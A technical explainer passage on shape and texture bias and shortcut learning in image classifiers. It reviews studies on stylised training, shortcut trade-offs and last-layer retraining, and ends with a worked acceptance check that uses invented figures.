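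| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

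Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers, yet the network did slightly worse on damaged photographs than one trained without altered pictures. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy on damaged photographs, although that network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as a strong form of augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

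They measure shape bias by counting shape answers, and on this measure training on edge drawings produces more shape bias than training on stylised photographs. The usual measure, the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, reverses the order because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers. Their conclusion holds either way, since the edge-trained network follows shape far more than the ordinary one on both measures and is no more robust.

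The study's training schedule is a weakness because, in the second stage, edge drawings counted for only a hundredth as much as photographs, while stylised photographs counted in full. The researchers chose the small weight because a larger one lowered ordinary accuracy, but it meant that the edge-trained network finished its training on less varied pictures. Stylised edge drawings had the same small weight, yet training with them led to a score almost 10 points higher than training with plain ones. This is the study's best evidence that varied style helps. The researchers found the same pattern with ResNet-50, whose accuracy on damaged photographs was 58.0% when trained without altered pictures, 52.2% with edge drawings and 78.2% with stylised photographs.

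### Why the correlations disagree

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. It tested them on ordinary photographs, damaged or unusually difficult photographs, renditions such as sketches, and adversarially altered images.

Shape bias fell steadily as accuracy on ordinary photographs rose. Among networks without adversarial training, a higher shape bias correlated with better results only on renditions, and only moderately. Adversarially trained networks did best on renditions and adversarial alterations when their shape bias was around 50%. Reliance on coarse structure did not predict results across the tests any better. Networks that could use some fine detail did better on every test except adversarial alterations, though even the best recognised only 9% of pictures from fine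 detail alone.

Other studies had found that networks with a higher shape bias were more accurate. Kim and colleagues reproduced both this result and its opposite on the original conflict images. The more accurate networks had a lower shape bias when they varied only the training of a ResNet-50, but a higher shape bias when they kept the training fixed and varied the architecture.

The two results are compatible because they come from different networks. In the first, strong adversarial training raises shape bias and lowers ordinary accuracy. In the second, the group of CNNs includes BagNets, which can't see whole objects. BagNet-9 has a shape bias of 7% and an accuracy of 46%, while the much deeper ResNet-152 has 29% and 78%. Neither correlation shows what would happen if a developer raised a particular network's shape bias.

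On REFINED-BIAS, which scores sensitivity to shape and texture separately, the more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tend to be more sensitive to both. One version with modern training is 80.3% accurate, 4 points above the standard network. It scores 0.75 for shape and 0.74 for texture, while the standard network scores about 0.57 for each.

Across CNN architectures, however, texture sensitivity falls as shape sensitivity rises. BagNet-9 scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, while ResNet-152 scores 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture. Kim and colleagues suggest that networks that combine information from larger areas are better at shape and worse at texture.

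Sensitivity and accuracy are linked partly because of how sensitivity is measured. Both cue scores measure how well a network recognises altered pictures of ImageNet classes, so a network that is better at recognition in general will tend to score higher on both. Shao and colleagues' experiment with frequency bands is better evidence on cause because they changed the cue by training. Moving networks towards the human band did not make them more resistant to adversarial alterations.

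### When one shortcut replaces another

A model can also stop using one shortcut and start relying more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. They found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on the other. They also found that nearly every modern ImageNet model they tested used watermarks as a cue. The effect was clearest for cartons, because many of ImageNet's carton photographs carry a watermark in Chinese characters.

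The earlier calculation for cows and camels shows how this can happen. The background matched the label in 950 of 1,000 photographs. Suppose that a watermark matches it in 900, regardless of the background. Before training, the learning signal for the watermark is (900 − 100) × 0.5 = 400. Once the model has fitted the background, the signal falls to

0.8 × (950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95) = 76.

If a developer balances the backgrounds, grass no longer predicts "cow". The watermark's signal then stays at 400 until the model learns another useful cue, so removing the grass shortcut makes the watermark easier to learn.

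Balancing the watermark as well requires equal numbers of photographs for every combination of animal, background and watermark, which makes eight groups instead of four. With two animals and five cues that each take two values, there are 64 groups, and some may contain no photographs.

### Retraining only the last layer

A training set with balanced groups can be very small. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so taking equal numbers from all four groups leaves 224. That is too few to train a large network well, but it may be enough to train just its final layer.

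Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They froze a network's features and trained a new final layer on a small set of pictures with balanced groups. Giving every group equal weight has a similar effect, and means minimising

(1/*G*) Σ_g (1/*n*_g) Σᵢ loss(**w** · *φ*(*x*ᵢ) + *b*, *y*ᵢ),

where *G* is the number of groups, *n*_g is the size of group *g*, the inner sum covers the pictures in that group, and *φ*(*x*ᵢ) holds the frozen features. Only **w** and *b* change. On standard tests for shortcuts, this matched or beat much more expensive methods.

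Because the features stay the same, the information about the bird must already have been decodable from them. Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the old final layer computes bird + 2 × background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network answers "landbird". If a new final layer computes bird + 0.2 × background, the same image scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the network correctly answers "waterbird".

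Mummadi and colleagues found something similar for damaged photographs. They froze the convolutional filters of an ordinary network and retrained only the scale and shift that its normalisation layers apply to each feature. Training on blurred pictures raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%, and training on speckle noise raised accuracy on that noise from 61.3% to 82.7%. Training on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had seen each kind of damage during retraining, so these figures don't measure robustness to kinds it hasn't seen. They are also less direct evidence that the network already had the useful features than results from training only a new final layer, because rescaling features in early layers changes what later layers compute.

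Last-layer retraining can't help if the features lack the necessary information. It also requires a developer to know which cue to balance, and a new final layer could still rely on a watermark that nobody labelled.

### A worked acceptance check

Suppose a model identifies cows and camels partly by the background, and its developers want to use it on farms in a new region. They retrain the last layer with balanced backgrounds in version A, and balance watermarks as well in version B. They set the limits before seeing results, and test the original model and both versions on the same pictures. The figures are invented.

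| Check | Limit | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target cue: gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds | At most 8 points | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Other cue: loss from adding a misleading watermark | At most 4 points | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Other cue: loss from removing colour | At most 6 points | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary accuracy | At least 94% | 95.8% | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Worst of four groups (animal and background) | At least 80% | 68% | 86% | 87% |
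| Worst of eight groups (watermark as well) | At least 80% | 63% | 71% | 84% |
| New dataset: photographs from farms in the region | At least 85% | 79% | 80% | 87% |

The developers also retrain a control model on the same number of pictures without balancing them. If the control scores about the same as the original model, the changes came from balancing rather than from the extra training.

Version A would pass if the developers checked only the background, ordinary accuracy and the usual four groups. They should reject it because it relies much more on watermarks and is hardly more accurate on the new farms. Version B passes every check. The developers should measure its score on the new dataset using photographs they set aside before testing version A. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the model until it passed by chance.

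The worst group must contain enough pictures for its score to support a decision. With 400 pictures in the group, an accuracy of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the true figure is probably above 80%. With 50 pictures, the margin would be about 10 points, and the developers would need to collect more pictures.

Version B is 1.5 points less accurate on pictures like those in the original test set and 8 points more accurate on pictures from the new region. If a proportion *p* of the pictures the model is used on come from the new region, overall accuracy changes by 8*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) points, which is a gain when *p* is above about 16%. The developers plan to use the model only in the new region, so they should accept version B.
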